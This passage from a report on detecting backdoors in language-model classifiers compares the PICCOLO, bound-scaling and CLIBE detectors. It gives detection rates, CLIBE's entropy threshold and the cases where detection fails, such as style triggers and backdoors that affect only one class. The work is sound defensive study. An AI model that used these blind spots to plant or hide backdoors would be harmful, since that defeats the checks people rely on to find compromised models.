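| Style | 13 | 25 | 95 |
| Sentence structure | 29 | 20 | 89 |

(One of PICCOLO's published rates for sentence structure contradicts the score printed beside it. If the score is right, the average is about 23 percent.)

Individual results differ widely from the averages. Bound-scaling detected all the style backdoors in RoBERTa models trained on short film reviews, but only one in 40 in RoBERTa models trained on Yelp reviews. A search for words can therefore sometimes detect a backdoor that has no fixed trigger phrase, but a defender cannot tell in advance whether it will.

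Zeng and colleagues' detector, CLIBE, searches for a change to the model's weights instead of its input. It makes small changes to one part of the model until the model gives a few texts of one class another label, then runs the changed model on other texts of the same class. In a backdoored model, the change can activate the neurons that normally respond to the trigger, and these neurons push nearly all texts towards the target label by similar amounts. In a clean model, the effect should vary more from text to text.

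The detector measures this variation by the entropy of the differences between the model's raw scores, and reports a backdoor if the entropy is below 2.0. In one example with toxic comments, a model with a style backdoor had an entropy of 1.11 and a clean model had 2.89. The method requires no assumption about the trigger's form, but it does not identify the trigger. It also requires some clean models for tuning; Zeng and colleagues used 16.

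CLIBE has more difficulty when the backdoor affects only one class. When backdoors of this kind used sentence-structure triggers in a news classifier, CLIBE detected 58 percent of the backdoored models, compared with 54 percent for PICCOLO and 50 percent for bound-scaling. PICCOLO had a slightly higher AUC than CLIBE, 0.78 against 0.76.
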